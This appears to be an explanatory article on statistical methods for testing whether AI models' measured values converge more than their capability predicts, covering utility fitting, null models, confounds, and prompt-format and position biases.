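# Testing whether AI models' values are more alike than their capability predicts

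## The claim that capable models share values, and why it needs a baseline

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from a vast amount of text how to continue a passage. If someone asks a model whether it would prefer a world in which global poverty falls by 10% or one in which it receives a kayak, it picks one. Its choices over thousands of such questions form a rough ranking of outcomes, which researchers can estimate, compare between models and track from one generation of models to the next. In this literature, a model's "values" are little more than that ranking, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels or wants anything.

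In February 2025 a group led from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reported that these orders become more alike as models become more capable. Their paper, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), called this "utility convergence". Not all the shared values are benign. The same group found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If different companies' models converge on the same values, they will also share any flaws in those values, and one company's model will be a poor check on another's.

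Capable models would look more alike than weak models even if their values were no more similar, because they answer more consistently and misread fewer questions. Both effects raise measured similarity, so researchers need to estimate how much they add before treating that similarity as evidence about values.

### From forced choices to a value vector

The standard method is forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues showed a model short descriptions of two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. The outcomes range from trivial ("You receive a kayak") to enormous (an asteroid devastates the Earth). They asked about each pair twenty times, ten in each order, because some models pick "A" regardless of which outcome it labels. The share of answers that favour outcome x over outcome y estimates the probability that the model prefers x.

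A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 possible pairs, which is too many to ask about. By default the group sampled 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 for 500, and favoured pairs that looked close in value or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.

To turn the choices into numbers they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

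P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the two means are equal, the formula gives 50%. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it gives Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares, and the resulting list of means, one per outcome, is the model's *value vector*. Only the gaps between the numbers carry information, since adding a constant to every mean leaves all the predicted choices as they were.

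Other groups use the Bradley-Terry model, which serves the same purpose but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, fitted it to the choices of 20 AI models and added a term that accounts for each model's tendency to favour the option in one position. They also made the models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences.

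A fitted vector is useful only if it predicts choices that were not used to fit it, and for recent models it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the forced-choice procedure on seven models in four domains. The fitted vectors predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits.

### The convergence result

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among their 500 outcomes from 18 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 5 proprietary ones. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Wang and colleagues now describe MMLU as saturated for many models.

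They compared the vectors in two ways. First, they computed the cosine similarity for every pair of models. This is the cosine of the angle between the two value vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed. In a grid of these similarities with the models sorted by MMLU score, the similarities rise substantially towards the corner where the strongest models are compared with each other. Second, they grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU accuracy, computed the standard deviation of the group's utilities for each outcome, and averaged over the outcomes. This average falls as MMLU accuracy rises. They report that the pattern holds across different model classes, and they suspect that overlapping pre-training data causes it, though they ran no experiment to check.

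The picture of convergence comes from models by only four developers, a narrower range than you might expect from the headline count. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the grid has 21 models: eight of Meta's Llama models, seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three from OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 are on the group's list of models but not in the grid.

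### What else changes with capability

The same experiments show that more capable models have more consistent preferences. Models with higher MMLU scores are more decisive, in that they favour one outcome of a pair more strongly and still favour it when the order is reversed. Their preferences also form fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues put the cycle rate below 1% for the largest models. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlates with MMLU scores at 0.756.

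Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when models chose which of two questions to answer. They used 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic ones designed to draw out the kind of text that models write when left free. The probability of a preference cycle fell with capability, at a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation is mechanical, since it weakened to −0.60 when they dropped the models that strongly favored the option in one position. In a second experiment, on occupational tasks, the correlation after this filtering was only −0.25 and indistinguishable from zero.

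Steadiness feeds straight into similarity. Suppose two models hold exactly the same values, but half the variance in each fitted vector is independent noise. The two vectors will correlate at about 0.5. Cut the noise to a tenth of the variance and the correlation climbs to 0.9, with no change in what either model values. A grid sorted by capability would show that as convergence. (Standard corrections for this kind of noise exist, but they need a measurement of how noisy each vector is.)

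Comprehension also produces agreement, because any competent reader will find the obvious order in a mixed list. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that models share a preference for saving a life over receiving money, and for money over debt. They tested five models on 50 outcomes in five settings, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The rankings from different settings correlated at 0.96 on average, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The correlation stayed high because it mostly reflects the big gaps between kinds of outcome, and disagreement within a kind barely affects it.

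Still, this doesn't refute the convergence claim, because removing noise can only uncover agreement that was already there. If capable models held unrelated values, their similarity would stay near zero even as their answers became steadier. The high similarity among the strongest models therefore shows that they agree about a good deal. Capability also doesn't force two value vectors to be similar. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians, the simulated values of Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of Donald Trump.

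People also pose a problem for the deflationary reading, since they understand the questions and still disagree. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models and 47 human participants a values questionnaire and a set of scenarios that call for a choice. The models' answers were strikingly uniform, unlike the humans'. But the average model's values correlated with the average human's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the scenarios, which suggests that the models cluster around an ordinary human ordering of values rather than a strange one of their own.

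Wang and colleagues also report a pattern that noise alone does not predict. On occupational tasks, weak models tended to resemble other weak models, and strong models other strong ones. If every model held the same values and weak models merely reported them badly, a weak model should agree more with a strong model than with another weak one, because the strong model adds less noise to the comparison. They suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently, or that some preferences emerge only with capability. They mention the pattern only in passing and did not test it, but a pattern like this could distinguish a change in values from a fall in noise.

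Mazeika and colleagues did not say how much similarity they expected. Their convergence section gives no predicted similarity for a pair of models with given MMLU scores, and no significance test. They did use random baselines elsewhere. A simulated model that flips a coin for every answer has an average confidence of 58.7% (twenty flips seldom split ten and ten), and its utility fit predicts 50.3% of held-out choices. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o are 90.3% and 92.0%. This comparison shows that GPT-4o isn't answering at random, but not how similar two models of its capability should be. They also checked that the vectors remain stable under translation, rewording and changes of label, but only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Instability in weak models would contribute most to a spurious trend.

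### The same finding in character traits

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) report convergence in something closer to personality than to values. They tested nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each trial, they told a model to adopt one of two character traits without revealing which. Another language model, GLM-4.5 Air, read the reply and judged which trait the model had adopted. After 10,256 trials per model, they computed Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, for 144 traits.

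The resulting rankings have an average correlation of 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models, ranging from 0.636 between Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.906 between the Claude and GPT models. Models agree most on the traits they adopt most, such as "structured" and "methodical", where a trait's rank has a standard deviation of 9.2 places across models. The standard deviation is 15.7 places for the traits they adopt least and 22.5 for those in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful". Some of this pattern comes from sorting the traits by average rank, since a trait can average close to first place only if nearly every model ranks it close to first.

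Common origins alone don't easily explain the similarities the study found. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 come from the same company and, the authors think, very likely from the same base model, yet their rankings correlate at 0.831, lower than GPT-5.1's correlation with a model from Anthropic. The authors call the convergence "overdetermined" because the companies draw on similar text, recruit from overlapping pools of human raters and train under similar safety constraints. A single judge scored every model, so any bias in its scoring would push all nine rankings in the same direction. All nine models are also recent and fairly strong, so the study can measure how alike capable models are, but without weaker models for comparison it can't show whether similarity grew with capability.

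### Null models, permutation tests and confounds

Whether 0.763 is high depends on what it is compared with. A *null model* provides the comparison by specifying how much similarity to expect if the effect being tested were absent. A very simple null model for the trait study has nine models ranking the 144 traits at random. A typical trait's rank would then vary between models by about 42 places, and the average correlation would be near zero. Even in the middle of the real list, where the models disagree most, ranks vary only about half as much, so we can immediately reject random ranking.

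A *permutation test* builds its null distribution by shuffling the data. Wang and colleagues scored each model's liking for nine industry sectors and found that pairs of models typically correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. To test how easily one pair could reach 0.5 by chance, an analyst shuffles the sector labels on one model's list, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. With only nine sectors, roughly 9% of the shuffles will reach 0.5 or more, so that correlation in a single pair is weak evidence that the two models share preferences. For ten types of question, the same group found a median correlation of 0.79, which fewer than 1% of shuffles would reach.

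A *confound* is a third factor that varies with the supposed cause and also affects the result. Steadiness of answering is a confound for the claim that capability makes values more alike, because it rises with capability and raises similarity by itself. Release date may be another. The low end of Mazeika and colleagues' grid includes two Llama 2 models from 2023, while the six strongest models all date from 2024 and may have more training text in common. A factor that does not vary with capability cannot produce the trend, however strongly it affects similarity. Shared developers, for example, do not explain the trend in that grid, because 4 of the 15 pairs come from the same company both among the six strongest models and among the six weakest.

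Random rankings and shuffled labels are weak baselines because they describe models that have nothing in common, which is implausible for models trained on much the same internet data. Rejecting such a null is easy and provides little evidence about values. A more useful baseline is the *capability-matched null*, under which similarity depends only on the models' capability. *Excess convergence* is the value similarity observed in the set of models under test (the *fleet*) minus the similarity predicted under this null. The convergence result lacks that prediction. Researchers have developed most of the parts of such a test, usually for other purposes, but no published study appears to have combined them and run the full test on values.

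## Deciding what the null model should assume

Two models may agree because they are answering the same question, are both capable enough to understand it, learned from the same text, or hold the same values for some other reason. An analyst building a null model decides which of these causes to assume, and agreement explained by those causes no longer counts as convergence.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, arrange such choices in a "null ladder". Each null model includes the one below it as a special case, so moving up the ladder never increases the amount of unexplained agreement. They developed the idea mainly for right and wrong answers to exam questions. For values, four rungs cover most questions a researcher might ask.

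| Null model | What the models share under it | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Nothing | The models have something in common, possibly just the ability to read the question |
| Question only | The question and the kind of answer it calls for | The models agree more than the question requires, perhaps because they are all capable |
| Capability | The question, and how well they handle it | Something besides capability makes them alike, perhaps a common origin |
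| Capability and lineage | All of the above, plus developers, base models and training data | They agree for a reason outside that list, such as rules of conduct that rival companies wrote separately but alike |

The capability-and-lineage null looks the most rigorous, but it can throw away the thing a researcher is looking for. An analyst who puts training data into the null will explain away the very cause that Mazeika and colleagues suspect, and may find no excess in a fleet whose members all hold the same values. That is a bad result for anyone worried about shared flaws, since a flaw is no safer for having a known source. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, treated common origins as part of the problem. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more uniform outcomes. (Their own tests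 of it gave mixed results, and the way developers adapted a shared model mattered a good deal.)

Researchers also have no natural point at which to stop making the null more flexible. Jo and colleagues prove that some null can exactly reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers, however correlated, while treating the models as independent. It simply gives each question a hidden setting that dictates which models will answer correctly, so no correlation is left to explain once the setting is known. With m models, 2^m settings are enough. When they fitted increasingly flexible nulls to real exam results, the unexplained correlations between models shrank towards zero. Finding some null that accounts for the similarity therefore proves very little. They advise researchers to choose nulls based on a theory of how agreement arises, not on the data, and to compare the results under every null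 they consider reasonable.

### A null that is too easy to beat

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs. They treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared them with scores for answers to different prompts.

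Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated that comparison on answers from 43 of the original models. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and a similarity of 0.8 was at the 99.95th percentile. But the paired answers can be about unrelated subjects. One might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers, whether models or people, will beat that baseline if they keep to the same topic.

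Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a question-only null, which compares answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To sort the answers by idea, they clustered the embeddings with an algorithm for 50 prompts. For 15 prompts, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the text and assign each answer one core idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 under the clustering and 0.70 under the labels. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, even though their answers expressed different ideas by construction.

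Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different ideas under the clustering and 3.1 times under the labels.

This remainder is hard to interpret. The null contains only pairs that disagree, so any group whose members sometimes have the same idea should score above it, including a group of people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The models may have narrowed to this one comparison, or they may be reproducing human habits faithfully. The remainder may also reflect more than agreement *between* models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) describes the pairs in that sampling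 experiment as coming from the same model. If so, part of the remainder is a model repeating itself.

The null might also be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on answers written by models, so it includes any style that models share. Style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Answers to different prompts have a median similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two models did. We can't tell whether style adds to similarity within a topic without human answers to the same prompts.

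Jiang and colleagues reported a count without a null model to compare it with. They pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models, picked out the 50 answers most similar to one another, and found that these came from about 8 different models. If each model's answers were completely separate from the others', the count would be 1, so 8 seems high by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. A random draw of 50 from the 1,250 answers would miss any given model with probability 0.125, so it would include an average of 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models. The count of 8 is between these extremes, somewhat nearer to 1. Nobody knows what count 25 diverse writers would produce, and even 22 is a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random draw.

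Research on values has the same problem. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 over 3,000 dilemmas. But the average human matched the average model about as closely, so most of the agreement seems to come from the questions. A better comparison could start from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which subtracted the average human rating of each moral vignette from the models' ratings. The models roughly followed the human ranking, but on average they judged breaches of loyalty less severely than people did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely. If two models differ from the human average in the same way on the same vignettes, the vignettes alone do not explain the similarity.

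### Estimating the null from the models under test

Most null models that include capability come from studies of exam answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for the agreement expected by chance from two models' accuracies, and still found that similarity rose with capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that both models got wrong, and found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

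Jo and colleagues changed one assumption. Two models that pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict, even if neither has any influence on the other and they share no quirks. They therefore used item response theory, a standard tool of educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

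Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the same function as in the Thurstonian model of choices. The analysis subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated what remained between models. Letting the items differ in difficulty substantially reduced the excess correlations, both for 72 models on 14,042 questions and for 451 models on 11,994 harder questions. Some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

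The earlier findings were not necessarily an artefact, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models whose similarity they were measuring. The excess correlations among OpenAI's models fell to the level of noise when they fitted the null to those models alone, but came back when they added other developers' models.

A smaller experiment, with 57 classifiers trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, shows the mechanism more clearly. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. Analysed on their own, the forests showed no excess correlation, because the null model treated every shared mistake as a hard case. Their similarity showed up only when the analysis included other types of classifier, which got some of those cases right.

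For values, the counterpart of difficulty is how appealing an outcome is to models in general. The average used to correct for this appeal has to come from outside the fleet. If an analyst subtracts the fleet's own average from each model's value vector, and every model holds identical values, only measurement noise remains. The test will then show no excess convergence even though the fleet has converged completely.

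### Capability as confounder, mediator or collider

Even with perfect data, it isn't obvious that the null should include capability. That depends on what capability causes and what causes it. Take post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and observe norms of conduct, and suppose the question is whether it makes values more alike. Here are three possible diagrams, with arrows running from cause to effect:

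- Confounder: post-training ← capability → steadier answers → measured similarity
- Mediator: post-training → capability → shared values → measured similarity
- Collider: post-training → capability ← pre-training text → shared values → measured similarity

In the confounder diagram, developers give their strongest models the most post-training, and stronger models also answer more consistently, which raises their measured similarity. Post-training and similarity then rise together even if post-training has no effect on values. Comparing models of equal capability removes this false association, and this is the best argument for a capability-matched null.

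In the mediator diagram, post-training makes models reason better, and better reasoning leads them to the same values, so the convergence is real and happens through capability. Comparing only equally capable models removes this effect, so the test can detect only convergence that happens in some other way.

The same thing happens if capability is the original cause, which is the natural reading of the claim that values converge as models become more capable. A capability-matched test can't confirm or refute that claim, because a fleet might show no excess agreement either if its values never converged or if capability caused all of the convergence. The test can only show whether the models agree more than their capability alone predicts.

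In the collider diagram, which is the least intuitive, rich pre-training text and heavy post-training both raise capability. Suppose each adds one point, developers choose the two independently, and only rich text makes values alike. Among models with exactly one point, those with heavy post-training all have poor text, so post-training will seem to make values less alike although it has no effect on them. The analyst creates this association, which is absent from the full set of models, by holding capability fixed. Choosing models from the top of a leaderboard can create the same kind of false association before the analysis begins.

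Observational data rarely show which diagram is right. Davey and colleagues compared 23 open-weight models with people in 13 languages. The better a model translated into a language, the more its repeated answers in that language resembled one another, relative to answers from different people. This held when they dropped cases where a model often strayed into another language, so garbled output is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But they did not change the models' competence or training, and they make no causal claim.

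A partial solution is to measure how consistently each model answers and correct for that directly. This removes much of the confounding without holding capability fixed, so the result still includes convergence that occurs through capability. Reporting the corrected similarity alongside the capability-matched excess would give a rough idea of how much convergence is associated with capability.

### Where the zero point can come from

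The expected similarity that the analyst subtracts can come from theory, people, control items or reference models, and each source brings its own assumptions.

The easiest way to set the zero point is with a formula or a shuffle, but chance similarity isn't always zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied the claim that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow. On some common measures, wider networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also get higher scores when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. After Gröger and colleagues used shuffling to correct for both effects, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, although the networks still had similar sets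 of items as close neighbours.

A correlation between two value vectors is safer because it averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Cosine similarity does so only if the analyst first subtracts the mean from at least one vector. With either measure, picking the most similar of several item lists reintroduces the search problem. Shuffling the items also provides only the random-answer null.

People are a natural reference for the question-only null. In a multilingual study, Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people to the same prompts. Repeated answers from one model scored 0.857, so different models are a little under halfway between the human level and a single model's agreement with itself. However, the human figure is based on about three answers per prompt, and the models wrote roughly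 four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues checked that length did not explain the result for repeated answers from one model, but they did not check this for answers from different models. A single model's agreement with itself is a useful reference even without human answers. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) reports that eight models gave the same answer 42.4% of the time on one set of open-ended questions, compared with 56.7% for a single model asked repeatedly.

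The choice of people for the human baseline also matters. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, argue that recruited participants are a poor baseline because giving everyone the same instructions makes them more alike. They instead used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance. After subtracting the overlap expected from sentence position and length, two readers shared 4.0% of their chosen sentences and the median pair of models shared 9.3%. Pairs of small models shared 4.1%, about the same as readers, while pairs of frontier models shared 16.4%. The procedure kept each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's, and treating the models the same way as the readers halved the gap between them.

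People may already agree so much on moral questions that models have little room to agree more. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports agreement of 0.881 among human annotators on ethical judgements, and even tighter clustering among frontier models. A newer difficulty is making sure that the responses come from people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Even an uncontaminated human sample would show only whether models are more alike than people, not whether they are more alike than their capability predicts.

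An analyst can also give the same models control questions that don't involve values, such as which of two distances is longer, in the same format as the value questions. Subtracting the models' similarity on the controls from their similarity on the value questions holds capability constant, because the models are the same. This method assumes that the control questions are as hard to read as the value questions and that their options are as closely matched. It is also a demanding test, because Goel and colleagues found that models' answers to exam questions become more similar as capability rises, even after allowing for accuracy. Models' values could therefore converge considerably without converging more than their answers to the control questions.

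Controls can also expose a faulty null. Nakayashiki and Watanabe included a procedure that chose sentences at random, which should show no excess agreement with any other procedure. Under an early version of their null, it had a clearly positive score against a rule that took the opening sentences. They traced the error to resampled sets that had shrunk, which made the expected overlap too small. After they corrected this, every comparison with the random procedure came within 0.006 of zero.

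**Reference models.** The most direct way to build a capability-matched null is to use other models of similar capability. The analyst must assume that these models have not also converged on the fleet's values. If they have, the expected similarity will be too high and the test will miss the convergence, much as the random forests masked one another's similarity. Jo and colleagues recommend assembling a diverse set based on what is known about models' contributors and architectures, though at the frontier there may be few candidates that don't share data or developers with the fleet. Regressing similarity on capability within the fleet can't replace a reference set, because with an ordinary intercept the residuals average zero however alike the models are.

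## Collecting answers: prompt format and refusals

After choosing a null model, the analyst must ask every model in the fleet and the reference set the same questions. Prompt layout affects their answers, and some models decline to answer. Either can make two models look more or less alike even if their values haven't changed.

### How format creates and hides agreement

Sending every model an identical prompt can inflate the agreement between them. For example, two models with no values in common might both answer "A" on the same 30% of items, whatever A happens to be, and choose independently with even odds on the other 70%. They will agree on all of the 30% and on half of the rest, which comes to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%. An analyst who expected 50% would report 15 percentage points of convergence. Shuffling the order of the options separately for each model removes those 15 points,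 because "A" then labels different outcomes half of the time.

Some real models share a bias toward one answer position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) had three language models judge pairs of replies. All three chose the second reply too often, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 60% of the time. They agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs but with people on only about 70%. The shared bias may explain some of that gap, but its average size isn't enough to tell how much. Two otherwise random models that each choose the second option 60% of the time will agree on 52% of items if the bias is spread evenly, but on 60% if they always choose the second option on the same fifth of the items and choose at random on the rest.

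Answers to yes-or-no questions can also be biased. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. Ratings can be biased too. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), every language model tested compressed the scale, and GPT-5.4 mini gave extreme ratings 2.4% of the time, compared with 27% for people. Models that keep their ratings near the middle will have similar ratings even if they rank the items differently. This compression affects the average difference between models' ratings but not the correlation between them.

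Format can also hide agreement. Suppose two models hold identical values but are undecided on 30% of the items. If one always answers "A" on those items and the other always answers "B", they will agree on only the remaining 70%.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that the pull toward the first or second option differs between models. When asked to choose between two baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first one 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time. With fictional cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models also differ on yes-or-no questions, with some strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". An analyst therefore can't borrow a correction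 from another study and has to measure these pulls in the models being tested, on the items in use.

### Asking in both orders

The simplest remedy is to present the options in both orders and average the results, as Mazeika and colleagues did. A model that always picks the first option then scores 50% for each outcome, which is correct because its answers contain no information about which outcome it prefers.

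Some models lose far more information this way than others. *WARP* (2026) recorded a tie if a model acting as judge changed its choice after the order was swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons, and DeepSeek v3.2 in up to 71%. Models with many ties give fewer firm choices, so their value vectors are noisier. Counting two ties as a match also brings back the original problem, because two models with strong position bias will tie on many of the same pairs and so look more alike.

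Swapping the order of the options is not enough for yes-or-no questions. If a model says "yes" when asked whether it approves of sacrificing one person to save several, the answer may reflect a judgement, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards the first option, since "yes" is usually printed first. The usual check is to ask whether the model *opposes* the sacrifice and see if the answer reverses. If it doesn't, the check can't show why.

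Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these features separately. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting), for a total of 1.35 million calls. Each comparison uses two versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as whether "yes" or "no" endorses the sacrifice. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses it when a pull towards "yes" would help, and p₋ the probability when the same pull would hurt. Then

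z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's stance and b measures the pull. A model that endorses the sacrifice 90% of the time in one version and 30% in the other has z = 0.2 and b = 0.6, so it leans slightly towards the sacrifice and heavily towards "yes". Both quantities run from −1 to 1.

Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, but the type of bias varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest overall bias, −0.91, which is the sum of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. It had no measurable preference for rejecting proposals as such.

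GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off showed the opposite pattern. Reversing the question gave a pull of −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, so the model would have passed the usual check. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, balanced their order and meaning, and found a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The usual check can miss this because "yes" is both a word and a verdict, and a pull against the word can offset a pull towards the verdict. However, the 0.42 fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

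Several models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, also tended to give the affirmative verdict. If every item in a values test asks whether something is acceptable, that tendency alone could make them agree. Asking each question in both directions and comparing the models' values of z corrects for this.

Pulls are also strongest when a model is nearly undecided. A model with a firm view gives the same judgement in both versions. Format therefore distorts answers most on contested items, where agreement would be most informative. This effect may also vary with capability, since Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models are more decisive, and *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger versions of a model usually spread their answers more evenly over the available labels. If weak models have strong pulls in different directions, removing those pulls will look like convergence,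 but if they share the same pulls, it will look like divergence. In Huang's study, however, bias did not consistently rise or fall with scale or release date, so more capable models may not give less biased answers.

### Paraphrases and crossed formats

Paraphrasing a question helps reduce the influence of any particular wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested whether models agreed with various statements, using five equivalent questions. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Wording accounts for only part of this variation, since two different wordings gave different answers 7.00% of the time on average, while asking the identical question twice did so 4.17% of the time.

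A paraphrase can also change the question. Blumer and colleagues had a language model turn "Which of these two names do you prefer?" into 50 variants, and found that some variants made particular preferences appear or disappear. For instance, asking which name a model would "select first" might favour names early in the alphabet. Averaging over many wordings reduces these effects, but it can't remove a bias that all the wordings share.

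To reduce similarity caused by the prompt format, an analyst can compare model i in one format with model j in another. If both models favour an outcome only because of how a forced choice presents it, that preference should not carry over when one of them rates the outcomes instead. The analyst fits a value vector for each model in each format, computes the similarity between i's vector in format f and j's vector in format g, and averages over all pairs of different formats.

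Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, supplies the numbers to see how much difference this could make. The study put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own forced choice
- a scale of rising costs described in numbers, to find the point at which the model stops accepting them
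- the same kind of scale described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth another

Three models gave too many unusable answers to be included in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance between models depended on the prompt format. In 200 simulated studies with no format effect, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

More importantly for convergence, much of the models' agreement depended on the format. An ordering of outcomes that the models shared in one format but not in the others accounted for 29.7% of all the variance, compared with 17.9% for the ordering they shared in every format. If we take these components at face value and remove the noise between repeats, two models should correlate at about 0.69 in the same format and about 0.26 in different formats, a drop of more than half.

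But a single model's vectors from two different formats should correlate at only about 0.30, so 0.26 is nearly as high as the similarity between two models could be. The five models may have almost the same underlying preferences, or the formats may measure different things. Forced choices and number-based scales produced orderings that correlated at 0.01, which favours the second explanation. Hung also could not rule out that the scale described in words was scored backwards, which would exaggerate the effect of format. Studies should therefore report similarity between models within a format and across formats, as well as each model's similarity to itself across formats. The choice of formats also matters. Forced choices and predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, so crossing them would remove very little.

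Researchers can also drop the labels. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to one side according to both families of judge, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from graded ratings.

### Thinking mode

Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can turn this on or off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off (instant mode) and on (thinking mode). Agreement among the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.781 in instant mode and 0.789 in thinking mode, a negligible difference. Pairs of models gave the same verdict roughly 90% of the time in instant mode and 91% in thinking mode.

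The average hides changes in both directions. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios in instant mode. On the other 21, thinking raised the number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but on four of the 79 it led one model to disagree with the rest. Madur cautions that the improvement would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Selection may also explain part of the improvement. The 21 scenarios are those on which the models happened to disagree in instant mode, so some would probably have moved closer to agreement on any second attempt, while agreement on the unanimous scenarios could not rise. Repeated answers seldom differed, so this effect may be small. Choosing the disputed scenarios from one batch of instant answers and measuring agreement on another would show how large it is.

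The amount of reasoning in "thinking" mode also varies. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 33 reasoning tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per call, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. In Huang's study, Sonnet 4.6 at its low-effort setting did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

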